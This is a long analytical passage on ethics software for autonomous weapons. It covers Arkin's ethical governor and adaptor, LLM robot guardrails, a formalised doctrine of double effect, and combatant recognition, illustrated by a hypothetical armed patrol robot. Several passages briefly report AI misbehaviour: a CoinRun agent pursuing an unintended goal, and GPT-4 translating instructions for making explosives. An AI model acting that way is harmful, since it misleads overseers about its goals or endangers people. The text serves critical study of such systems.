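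The ethical governor keeps its rules in two stores. The permanent one contains prohibitions from the law of war, and changing it requires two-key permission. The other contains the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can forbid attacks or require them. Each rule has a description that an operator can read, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. For example, the rule on cultural property forbids an attack when the robot has identified a target and that target is near a cultural landmark.

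A constraint interpreter compares the statements with the active rules. If the proposal passes, a collateral damage estimator searches for a way to carry it out with tolerable harm to civilians and their property. The last component, the "lethality permitter", controls whether the weapon can fire.

### Four tests

The procedure runs only while someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility, which a separate component called the responsibility advisor handles. The proposed attack must then pass four tests:

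1. The robot has identified the target with sufficient certainty. If it has not, it holds fire and can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. No active prohibition applies. If one does, the robot holds fire, reports and replans. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. At least one active obligation to engage applies.
4. Some way of attacking keeps the expected harm acceptable, given the importance of the target.

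An attack that passes the second test is permissible, but the governor forbids firing unless it is also obligatory. A rifleman whose orders say he *may* shoot armed fighters can let one walk away, but the robot never has that choice. This requirement is stricter than the proof of permissibility that Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed.

The procedure can also require the robot to attack. If an obligation applies and the other tests are passed, it ends in "engage target", with no step at which the robot might refrain. The law of war restricts attacks and rarely requires them, so the obligations come from the rules of engagement alone. A commander who enters "engage enemy convoys" therefore decides in advance that the robot will attack every enemy convoy it meets that day, provided the other tests are passed.

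For the fourth test, the estimator starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and finds the one with the least expected harm. If even that is too much, it tries the next weapon, and if no weapon is left, the robot holds fire. The prototype used this table to decide how much was too much:

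| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The values were hypothetical, but the table shows how the governor applies the word "excessive". People fill in the cells beforehand, someone rates the target, and the program looks up the answer. The people who fill in the cells may judge badly. In this version, a rating of 5 removes the upper limit, even though a legal limit applies to every target.

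### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft hunting enemy troops and vehicles. They set the aircraft's control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. Military necessity was 2 on the scale above.

In one demonstration, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft identified enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The fighters were inside a kill zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack.

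In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out the target, and an obligation to engage convoys applied. The estimator rejected release points from which a 500-pound guided bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment block. It then found one that spared both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi. The governor approved it because the target's rating allowed for a possible civilian death.

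The taxi case shows a weakness in the search. The estimator stops at the first weapon with a tolerable result, so it did not evaluate the aircraft's four Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away and a missile only up to 20 feet. But the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, and a missile only 20 per cent. Four missiles together would have had about a 59 per cent chance, if each hit or missed independently. Lawyers could disagree about whether that was a real alternative, but the duty to choose the means that spare civilians most requires someone to consider the question, and this procedure does not compare the weapons.

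The demonstrations showed that the components work together and that the program applies its rules as written. But they were run in simulation, so they did not test whether a robot could obtain the evidence the rules require. The designers assumed accurate identification, which Arkin and colleagues concede was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The rules were also simple, written in propositional logic, which treats "the target is near a landmark" as a single unit and cannot express "for every person in the doorway". The demonstrations also involved an aircraft above mapped buildings, which is an easier case than a robot in a village lane.

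### The patrol's robot beside a mosque

Suppose the sergeant has switched on the armed robot's autonomous firing, and a man with a rifle shoots at the patrol from a wall ten metres from the village mosque. The robot is 95 per cent certain that he is a fighter, which is above the 90 per cent threshold. But the map marks the mosque as a cultural landmark and the man is too close to it, so the second test fails and the robot holds fire while he keeps shooting. Moving the robot does not help, because the test uses the target's distance from the mosque.

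Here the coded rule is stricter than the law. The law protects the mosque but not a gunman standing near it, and a soldier could lawfully shoot him with one aimed round. A ban on firing near landmarks makes more sense for an aircraft with 500-pound bombs than for a machine gun at 40 metres. Designers could write a more precise rule based on where the bullets would land, but the robot would then need to predict where they would land reliably.

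The man now runs 80 metres down the lane, and the prohibition no longer applies. He is a lawful target, but if he is only carrying his rifle and the robot's only active obligation is to engage people who are firing on the patrol, it still holds fire. If he fires again, the estimator begins its search. The robot has one weapon, so the estimator can vary only the robot's position. From the end of the lane, its bullets would go through a house with a family inside, but from the well there is a thick stone wall behind him, so the robot drives there and fires. If he drops the rifle and raises his hands before it arrives, and its software recognises the gesture, the robot should hold fire and call the soldiers to take him prisoner.

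The map may also be incomplete. If villagers pray in an ordinary house that is not marked on the map, the rule on cultural property will not protect it.

### What a filter cannot do

Suppose one of the soldiers lies wounded in front of the gunman beside the mosque. The armed robot could drive between them as a shield or clear a path for the casualty robot. The governor approves, changes or blocks proposed attacks, so it cannot make the robot do either. It can request a different plan from the planner, but none of its rules require the new plan to protect anyone, so a robot that never fired or moved would not violate the governor's rules.

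The "obligations" in the third test are conditions for approving an attack that other software has already proposed, so they do not change this. If that software overlooks the gunman, no obligation prompts the robot to act.

Other designs can start an action. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that triggers required behaviour when a rule's condition is met. Its developers tried it on ARI, a humanoid robot acting as a care assistant, which asked its user whether to rest, stop or continue an exercise session. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) puts the moral reasoning before the decision. One module works out which kinds of action are permissible, another chooses the most useful action of those kinds, and a guard checks the result. In the lane, the first module could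 select "protect the casualty" before any software had proposed a shot. Jahn and colleagues' example is an AI therapist that has to intervene when a patient is at risk of self-harm, and nobody has yet shown that the design works in combat.

The governor also takes little account of past actions. *Mechanical Conscience* objects that such systems judge individual actions or short plans rather than a whole course of behaviour. At a necessity rating of 2, the governor permits low collateral damage in each attack, so it could approve ten attacks in a row that each endangered a taxi.

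### The ethical adaptor

Arkin's laboratory built a second component, the ethical adaptor, to restrict a robot's weapons after a bad outcome. The adaptor keeps a running total called "guilt", although Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it estimated beforehand with the damage that it and nearby troops observe. If the observed damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, guilt rises. Criticism from an operator also raises it. Guilt cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

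In simplified form, the amount added after an attack is

guilt = a × (sum of each kind of harm × its weight).

The full version also includes an operator's input and a threshold for the individual robot. The factor *a* is 1 when the mission's military necessity is low, 0.75 when it is medium and 0.5 when it is high. The demonstration gave a weight of 1 to each civilian casualty, 50 to civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance justified, and 25 to excessive damage to buildings. It gave a friendly casualty infinite weight.

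In that demonstration, a simulated uncrewed helicopter bombed an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The adaptor counted one step of excess for each kind of harm:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The guilt level passed the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disabled them. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles, and more civilians died than it had estimated. Guilt then reached its maximum of 100 and every weapon shut down, but the helicopter could still do reconnaissance.

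The designers chose these numbers as arbitrary placeholders, but better ones would not fix every problem. The robot's own assessment adds guilt only for harm above its estimate. If the helicopter had predicted both deaths and the damage, and the target's rating had allowed them, its guilt total would have stayed at zero unless a person objected. The adaptor therefore mainly responds to poor prediction. This is useful, because a robot that keeps underestimating harm should not be using bombs, but it does not limit the total number of civilians killed.

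It suits the patrol's robot less well. The robot has only a machine gun, so it has no smaller weapons to fall back on. If one of its bullets wounded a soldier in the patrol, the infinite weight would disarm the robot at once, perhaps while the other seven soldiers were relying on its fire. The operator could override this by explicitly accepting responsibility, if the radio link was working.

### After the Army project

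Arkin delivered the final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, to the Army Research Office in September 2009. When the technology writer Paul Hyman asked whether the Defense Department would use the design, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback". But the department kept talking to him, which he took as a possible sign of interest.

The published work moved towards caregiving. Arkin told Robohub about an "intervening" governor that helps manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse to the model of guilt, for robots that look after children or old people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on how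 a robot might reconcile ethical theories that give different answers.

### Governors for robots run by language models

A separate check matters more now that engineers use language models to plan what robots do. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models on their compliance with the law of war in 136 military scenarios, with results ranging from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware. A robot that has to work without a radio link may be limited to models closer to that size. Other models turn camera images directly into movements, and *HazardArena* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether what they have learned about danger reliably keeps them from acting unsafely.

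The simplest remedy is to put the rules in the prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a set of natural-language rules like this a constitution, and proposes ways to amend it automatically when it performs badly. But a constitution in a prompt only guides the planner and can't block its output, as a governor can.

RoboGuard is closer to Arkin's design. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Pappas and Hassani, 2025) describes its two stages. First, a language model that malicious prompts cannot reach turns general safety rules into precise constraints for the robot's surroundings. In the patrol's village, it might turn "do not endanger civilians" into "never enter the clinic yard". A logical procedure then corrects the plan to satisfy those constraints, staying as close as possible to what the user wanted. According to *Harnessing Embodied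 Agents* (2026), RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. It checks the plan before the robot starts, so it would not detect a child who ran into the lane halfway through.

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested a governor of this general kind on a military task. Drones and ground robots guarded the four gates of a simulated checkpoint. For each order, the software retrieved the three most relevant rules, a language model wrote a plan, and a second model, JudgeLLM, checked it. One order, to send everything to the east gate, broke a rule that every gate must stay covered. With Gemma-2B, the smallest of the four models tested, the system succeeded on all ten orders and took 4.17 seconds on average.

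Ten orders are too few to establish reliability, and JudgeLLM was the same model as the planner with different instructions, so both could miss the same problems. The main success score also came from JudgeLLM's verdicts, although Gemma-2B also scored 100 per cent on a stricter measure. Retrieval is another weakness because the system selects only three rules by comparing their wording with the order, whereas Arkin's interpreter checks every active rule. An order to "clear the white building by the well" might not retrieve the rule about the clinic, even if the white building is the clinic.

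A learned check can also miss too many unacceptable tasks. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a small language model trained to score written task descriptions for risk. When the score exceeds a threshold, a simulated robot arm moves to a safe position. The model classified about 73 per cent of descriptions correctly, but it passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, nearly a third, an error rate that would rule it out for use on a weapon.

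Companies say less about their safeguards. Scout AI, which has demonstrated weapons controlled by large AI models, told TechSpot that its software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement. That could mean that a separate component checks the model's decisions before a weapon fires, or that the rules are written into the model's prompt.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, return to explicit rules. Officers would write rules of engagement and the commander's intent as clauses that a program can check, and the robot would test each action against them before taking it. In their fictional example, a rescue drone in the mountains carries the clauses on a dedicated chip, so they still apply when it loses contact. The mission plan sets limits at which the drone's authority to continue expires. An expiry time that suits a rescue drone might not suit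 an armed robot covering a soldier. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

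## Intended harm and side effects

The harm table in Arkin's governor limits how much civilian harm an attack may cause, but not how the harm may come about. Suppose two attacks carry the same risk of killing the same woman. In the first, the robot fires at an enemy gunner next door to her. In the second, it fires into her room so that her screams will draw the gunner away from his gun. Many people would judge the second attack much worse, and the doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to explain why.

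### Walzer's second intention

Under the doctrine of double effect, an act with a harmful side effect can be permissible if the harm is neither intended nor a means to the good, and the good sufficiently outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if they aim to save their own life and use no more force than necessary. The usual military example compares a bomber pilot who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who bombs a military target, foreseeing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the first pilot's act is wrong, but the second's may be permissible if the harm is proportionate.

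The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought it too lenient to require only that soldiers not intend to harm civilians. As Luban (2011) explains in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, Walzer wanted soldiers also to intend not to harm them. A soldier can meet the first requirement by concentrating on the enemy and then doing exactly what he was going to do anyway. To meet the second, he must take precautions to reduce the harm he foresees, even at some risk to himself. Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although Germans could have come out shooting.

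Walzer's objection applies more strongly to robots, because a programmer can narrow a robot's intentions by deleting a line from its list of goals, while a soldier has to deceive himself to narrow his own.

### The doctrine as a set of conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, expressed the doctrine as conditions that a program can check, using the deontic cognitive event calculus. They chose it partly because experiments had found that people's answers to moral dilemmas follow it, whatever their background. An action passes if it meets five conditions:

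1. It is not forbidden. People have to supply the ranking of actions that settles this.
2. Its net utility is greater than a threshold, γ. Utility is a number for how good or bad a state of affairs is.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect, and this effect is large enough to satisfy condition 2 without help from any other benefit.
4. The program cannot prove that the agent intends any of the bad effects.
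5. The program can prove that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

An agent meets Condition 4 unless the program finds proof of a bad intention. If the record of a robot's goals is incomplete, the program may miss that proof and pass the robot.

For condition 2, the program looks at every moment up to a chosen time horizon and calculates

net utility = Σ (utility of states the action starts − utility of states it ends).

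A death that the action prevents never occurs, so neither part of the sum includes it. The benefit appears only when the outcome is compared with what would have happened without the action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each of their scenarios with and without the action.

Condition 5 needs a test for what counts as a means. The program deletes every statement about the people and objects involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. The bad effect was only a side effect if the good effect still follows, and a means otherwise.

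Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move. In the first version, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5. Both actions kill one person and save two, so both pass condition 2. If the program deletes the person on the side track, the switch still saves the two, so that death is a side effect. If it deletes the person the agent would push, nothing stops the trolley. Pushing therefore fails condition 5, the only condition that separates the two cases.

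Simulating the events took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds per run, and all the computation for both scenarios took just over four seconds. Newer hardware would be faster, but each scenario had fewer than 40 formulas and three people at risk. A village street has many more people and objects, and proof search in this kind of logic has no guaranteed time limit.

The same laboratory later modelled a case closer to combat. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes an AI system that guards firearms and locks any gun whose use would be unethical. In one simulation, the system proved in under a second that it had to lock an attacker's rifle. In another, it took three seconds to prove that it must not lock the police's guns, because killing the attacker would save four officers.

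### The gunner and the woman next door

Suppose a gunner in a village house has pinned down four of the patrol's soldiers, and a woman is in the next room. If the armed robot holds fire, each soldier has a 40 per cent chance of being killed, which makes 1.6 expected deaths. If it fires at the gunner, each soldier's risk falls to 10 per cent and expected deaths among them fall to 0.4, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a bullet will go through the wall and kill the woman. The 2017 formalisation cannot represent uncertainty, so this example extends it by weighting each death by its probability. The example also counts each death once, however long the time horizon.

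Firing saves 1.2 soldiers and kills 0.3 civilians on average, for a net utility of 0.9. The robot may fire if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 1, and the doctrine does not specify which threshold is right.

This calculation leaves out the gunner's death because he is a lawful target. The trolley simulations counted every death as −1. If the gunner's death also counted as −1, and he were certain to die, the net utility would be −0.1 and the robot could not fire at any positive threshold. Whether an enemy's death counts as 0 or −1 therefore matters more here than which threshold is chosen.

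Suppose instead that the woman is the gunner's mother, and the robot has no clear shot at him. It could fire into her room so that he leaves his gun to pull her out. The risks are the same as before, so the net utility is again 0.9. The rule of distinction forbids this plan, so it should fail condition 1. Even if the programmers had omitted that rule, condition 5 would block the plan. If the program deletes the mother from its model, the gunner has no reason to leave his gun and the soldiers stay pinned down, so harming her is a means of saving them. In the first plan, the program can delete the woman next door from its model and the robot still saves the soldiers.

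### Where the utilities come from

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assumed that someone had already supplied the utility function, and noted that learning one may be very hard. Their own function covers only deaths, so a robot using it would give no weight to blinding a child.

The threshold also has a flaw that better utilities would not fix. The doctrine requires the good to outweigh the harm by a significant amount, but γ only sets a fixed minimum difference between them. Killing 100 people as a side effect of saving 101 gives a net utility of 1, the same as killing one as a side effect of saving two, and both pass a threshold of 0.5. A minimum ratio of good to harm would avoid this.

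### When good and harm involve the same things

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called their definition of a means "far from perfect". It becomes unintuitive when the two effects share objects. In their example, hitting a window with a bat breaks the window. If the program deletes the bat and the window, the window no longer breaks, but a window that doesn't exist couldn't break whatever anyone did with the bat.

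The problem is serious for a robot that carries casualties. Suppose it could drag a soldier out of a burning house but would break his arm in the process. The broken arm is a side effect. But the injury and the rescue both involve the soldier, so once the program deletes him, it can no longer conclude that he survives. The test therefore classes the broken arm as a means of saving him, and the robot has to leave him in the house.

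The wording of an effect can also change whether the program counts it as a means or a side effect. If a programmer describes the harm to the woman next door as "the woman is dead", the program deletes only the woman. The robot can still save the soldiers without her, so the program counts her death as a side effect. If the description is "the robot's gun has killed the woman", the program also deletes the gun. The robot cannot save the soldiers without the gun, so the program counts the same death as a means.

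The test is too lenient in the gunner's case. The robot saves the soldiers by shooting him, so his death would ordinarily count as a means. But if the program deletes him from the scenario, the threat disappears and the soldiers are safe, so the test classifies his death as a side effect. In this case the result allows a lawful shot, but the test would also classify the death of a frightened child who had picked up a grenade as a side effect, and only the other conditions could then protect the child.

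Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketched a different test for planning software, based on the plan's steps. A bad effect is a means if one step requires it and a later step produces the good effect. The test correctly excludes the broken arm, since no step in the rescue requires one. However, it does not check whether the two steps are connected, so anything an early step requires would count as a means to any good effect that follows.

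### What a robot intends

In the trolley simulations, the agent's intentions came from its obligations. The program gave the agent a duty to save the two people, so the calculus derived an intention to save them. Condition 4 was easy to satisfy because the program gave the agent no duty to kill.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with the doctrine of double effect, because it didn't intend the harm. To tell the cars apart, a checker needs access to their goals. A conventional planner lists its goals explicitly, but a system that turns camera images directly into movements may not, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered it impossible to verify a complete black box. Asking the system what it intends helps only if its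 answer is accurate.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that does not depend on such a list. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. The loss of the car is an unintended side effect, since he would light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed some other way.

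The same comparison works for the patrol's robot, if it minimises expected deaths and does not count the gunner's:

| Option | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Fire at the gunner | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Hold fire, with the gunner certain to stop anyway | 0.4 |
| Hold fire, with the woman in the same danger anyway | 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 |

If the gunner were going to stop anyway, holding fire would be better than firing, so the robot intends to stop him. Holding fire would still be much worse if the woman were in the same danger anyway, so the robot does not intend to endanger her. In the plan involving the gunner's mother, the danger to her makes him stop. If she were in that danger anyway, holding fire would lead to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 expected deaths, the same as firing, so the robot intends to endanger her.

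It does not intend to kill her, though, because the plan works whether or not she dies. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, which arises when a harm is so close to an agent's means that calling it a side effect seems evasive. If programmers list only deaths as bad effects, the plan passes condition 4, so they would also need to list endangering a civilian. The deletion test avoids this problem because it removes the mother. In this respect it resembles the philosopher Warren Quinn's revision of the doctrine, which focuses on whether an agent deliberately involves people in order to benefit from their involvement, even if the harm itself is of no use.

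Ward and colleagues also offered a way to test intent without looking inside the system, which is to guarantee an outcome and watch whether the system's behaviour changes. They applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. An army could run a similar test on an armed robot in simulation. If the robot keeps firing at the house after the gunner has fallen silent, stopping him was not its only reason to fire.

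The method can mislead when the change also gives the system new information. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused to translate them when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, but the test implies that the model had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives.

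A robot's intentions depend on what it believes, whichever definition of intention its designers use. Ward and colleagues discuss an old example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle, but he did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Likewise, a robot that mistakes the village baker for a fighter and shoots him does not intend to kill a civilian, so conditions about intention do not protect him.

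Seumas Miller (2025) argues that a machine can aim at a goal but cannot act for the sake of a moral end, because it does not recognise moral reasons as moral. At best, he argues, it follows non-moral substitutes, such as a rule to shoot only at armed figures in a certain uniform. If he is right, a robot cannot have the respect for civilians that Walzer wanted soldiers to show. But the comparison of options above does not require respect, and it can still reveal a plan that works by endangering someone. Designers have good reason to reject such plans whether or not the machine recognises moral reasons.

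### The condition left out

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added an informal condition that, if there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act. They left this condition out of the formal version because it requires reasoning about situations that do not exist, which is computationally hard. In 2021, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola still left it for future work.

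A robot without feelings cannot regret anything, but the condition also requires the harmful action to be unavoidable. The five formal conditions do not test this, because they examine one action at a time. Suppose the armed robot could drive to the gunner's doorway and fire from there. This would cut the risk to the woman next door from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, but the delay would raise the soldiers' expected deaths from 0.4 to 0.7. The net utility would be 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, compared with 0.9 for firing at once. Both actions pass at a threshold of 0.5, so the program would approve whichever one the robot proposed, and a robot that maximised utility would fire at once.

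Walzer's version might require the doorway, because under it soldiers must accept some extra danger to protect civilians, though philosophers disagree about how much. Danger to the robot itself is much easier to accept, since only equipment would be lost. A program that included Walzer's requirement would have to compare each proposed attack with the alternatives and contain a figure for the extra risk soldiers should bear. Designers could also test whether the robot avoids unnecessary harm without inspecting its program, by giving it a harmless way to stop the gunner in simulation and seeing whether it uses it.

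### Triple effect and self-sacrifice

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for cases that double effect seems to judge too harshly. In the usual example, the side track loops back to the main one, and only hitting the person on the loop stops the trolley before it reaches the larger group. That person's death or injury is a means of saving the group, yet many people think turning the trolley is permissible. Triple effect allows an agent to rely on such a harm as long as the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions are stricter, so any action that meets them also satisfies triple effect.

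The stricter rule is safer for an armed robot. If a robot's intentions are just the goals on its list, the doctrine of triple effect would let it exploit the danger to the gunner's mother as long as nobody had listed that danger as a goal.

Self-sacrifice is another awkward case for double effect. Defenders of the doctrine have said that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends only to shield his comrades and merely foresees his own death. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replied that if someone else had pushed him onto the grenade, everyone would say that person had used him as a means. The soldier's body shields his comrades in the same way in both cases, so his death should count as a means in both.

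In the Rensselaer group's later model, Govindarajulu and colleagues accept this but add an exception. An agent may use a harm as a means if it knows that the harm falls only on itself. This requires a special kind of self-knowledge, because a robot might know that "unit 2" will be destroyed without knowing that it *is* unit 2. The first two conditions also now depend on beliefs instead of facts, so the agent need only believe that its action is not forbidden and that enough good will come of it.

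Under this version, the casualty robot may roll onto a grenade to protect the soldiers around it, but not while it is carrying a wounded man. The armed robot may not push the casualty robot onto the grenade if destroying a robot counts as a bad effect. If a destroyed robot has a utility of 0, the original conditions already permit both acts.

### Philosophers who reject the doctrine

T. M. Scanlon and David McCarthy, among others, have argued that whether an act is permissible does not depend on intentions in the way the doctrine supposes. On this view, a bad intention shows a fault in how someone decided, but it does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong. So if the patrol's robot may fire at the gunner, it may do so whatever its reasons.

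Even if that is right, examining a robot's reasons for acting is useful in practice because an army may load the same software onto hundreds of machines. Software that treats danger to civilians as a means to its goal may do no extra harm in one village and a great deal in the next, so this fault matters even before it leads to a wrongful act.

Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre also criticised the doctrine for explaining little. They argued that its requirement that the good outweigh the harm is vague, and that once someone explains why a particular harm is acceptable, the doctrine adds nothing to the justification. The formalisation partly supports this criticism. The ranking of actions, the utilities and the threshold settle much of the gunner case, and none of them comes from double effect. But the plan involving the gunner's mother had the same net utility as the direct shot, and the doctrine's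 ban on using harm as a means would have ruled out that plan even without a specific rule against attacking civilians.

Experiments by Joshua Knobe raise a further doubt about the doctrine. They suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If so, people who apply the doctrine may call a harm intended partly because they have already decided that the act is wrong. A program that applies one fixed test to every case avoids this while it runs, but its programmers could still do it when they choose how to describe each effect.

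Designers don't have to rely on the doctrine alone. *Embedded ethics* models it alongside utilitarian and duty-based ethics and applies all three to a dilemma involving a drone. A cautious robot could hold fire whenever such models gave conflicting answers. The law also imposes duties that the doctrine lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers' examples of permissible bombing never mention the duty to warn civilians, so a patrol robot could meet all five conditions and still break the law.

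## Recognising who may be attacked

The law of war, the ethical governor and the doctrine of double effect all treat combatants differently from civilians, but each depends on someone having already told the two apart. That is hard for a machine because "combatant" is a legal status. A person or a program has to infer it from a few minutes of camera footage showing a man's clothes, what he is carrying and what he does.

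### A person, a weapon and a part in the fighting

In a war between regular armies, most members of the armed forces are combatants whatever they are doing, although the law protects their medics and chaplains. Against an irregular group, more depends on conduct. On a widely used reading of the law, people who fight for the group on a lasting basis are lawful targets even between battles. Everyone else loses protection from attack only "for such time" as they take part directly in the fighting, in the words of *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36. A villager who shot at the patrol yesterday and is feeding goats today could belong to either category. Which one depends on his past conduct, which the robot's sensors cannot show.

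Recognition therefore involves three tasks. Detecting a person means picking out a warm, human-sized shape from the background. Detecting a weapon means telling a rifle from a spade. Judging participation means working out what the person is doing and why. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) sketched a rule that covers only the first two tasks. Under this rule, a robot would treat any human-sized heat signature as an enemy soldier if it was within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He thought this might work in some settings. In the patrol's village, the robot would classify a shepherd with a shotgun and all eight of the patrol's own soldiers as enemies, but would miss a man directing mortar fire at them by telephone.

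A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but Noel Sharkey points out in *Killing Made Easy* that the instruction is useless without a definition of "civilian" that a computer can apply. The law defines civilians as people who do not belong to certain categories of fighter. Sharkey argues that telling civilians from fighters requires understanding people's intentions, and gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Sensors and software have improved greatly since he wrote, but mainly at finding people and objects.

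*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a reply to critics of autonomous weapons, points out that the task is often easier when regular armies fight each other. Much of that fighting is directed at equipment, so a weapon mostly has to recognise a tank or a bunker. Where soldiers wear uniforms, it has to recognise the uniform about as well as a human soldier could. This is a good argument for using such weapons against a column of tanks, but a weaker one for using them in a village whose defenders may be wearing civilian clothes.

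There are civilians even on Ukraine's front line. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a video in which a 77-year-old woman was struggling to leave the ruined town of Lyman when a remotely guided robot drove up carrying the message "grandma, sit down". Its operators had seen an old woman who needed help, but software that only detected people would have registered her in the same way as a Russian rifleman.

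### When most alarms are false

A classifier can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose the patrol's robot sees 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants, and its software is right 95 per cent of the time about each group:

| | Flagged as combatants | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
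| Everyone | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged people, or 28 per cent, are combatants. A robot that fired at everyone it flagged would attack 49 civilians. Civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so even with a small error rate among civilians, the robot flags more of them than combatants.

In general, if *p* is the share of combatants in the crowd, *s* the share of combatants whom the software flags and *f* the share of civilians whom it flags by mistake, then

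share of flagged people who are combatants = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The false-alarm rate *f* matters most here. If the software identified all 20 combatants but still flagged 5 per cent of civilians, the share of flagged people who were combatants would rise only to 29 per cent. If it still identified 19 combatants but flagged just 0.1 per cent of civilians, it would raise about one false alarm, and the share would be about 95 per cent.

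The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the software is used. In a trench system where 900 of the 1,000 people are combatants, the original software would flag 855 of them and 5 civilians, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct. An army could test it there, accurately report excellent results, and then use it in a village where most of its alarms would be false.

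If the designers of Arkin's governor treat "right 95 per cent of the time" as "95 per cent certain about this man", every flagged villager passes a certainty threshold of 90 per cent, although the chance that a flag is correct is 28 per cent.

A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. The software would then flag about 18 combatants and 2.5 civilians both times, so 88 per cent of the people flagged twice would be combatants. But a spade on a man's shoulder that resembles a rifle in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, so a view from the casualty robot, on the other side of the lane, is more useful than ten further frames from the same camera. Conduct is even stronger evidence, because nearly everyone who is shooting at the patrol is a combatant.

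The same software could still help a soldier decide whom to watch, because only 1 of the 932 people it did not flag is a combatant.

### The soldiers beside the robot

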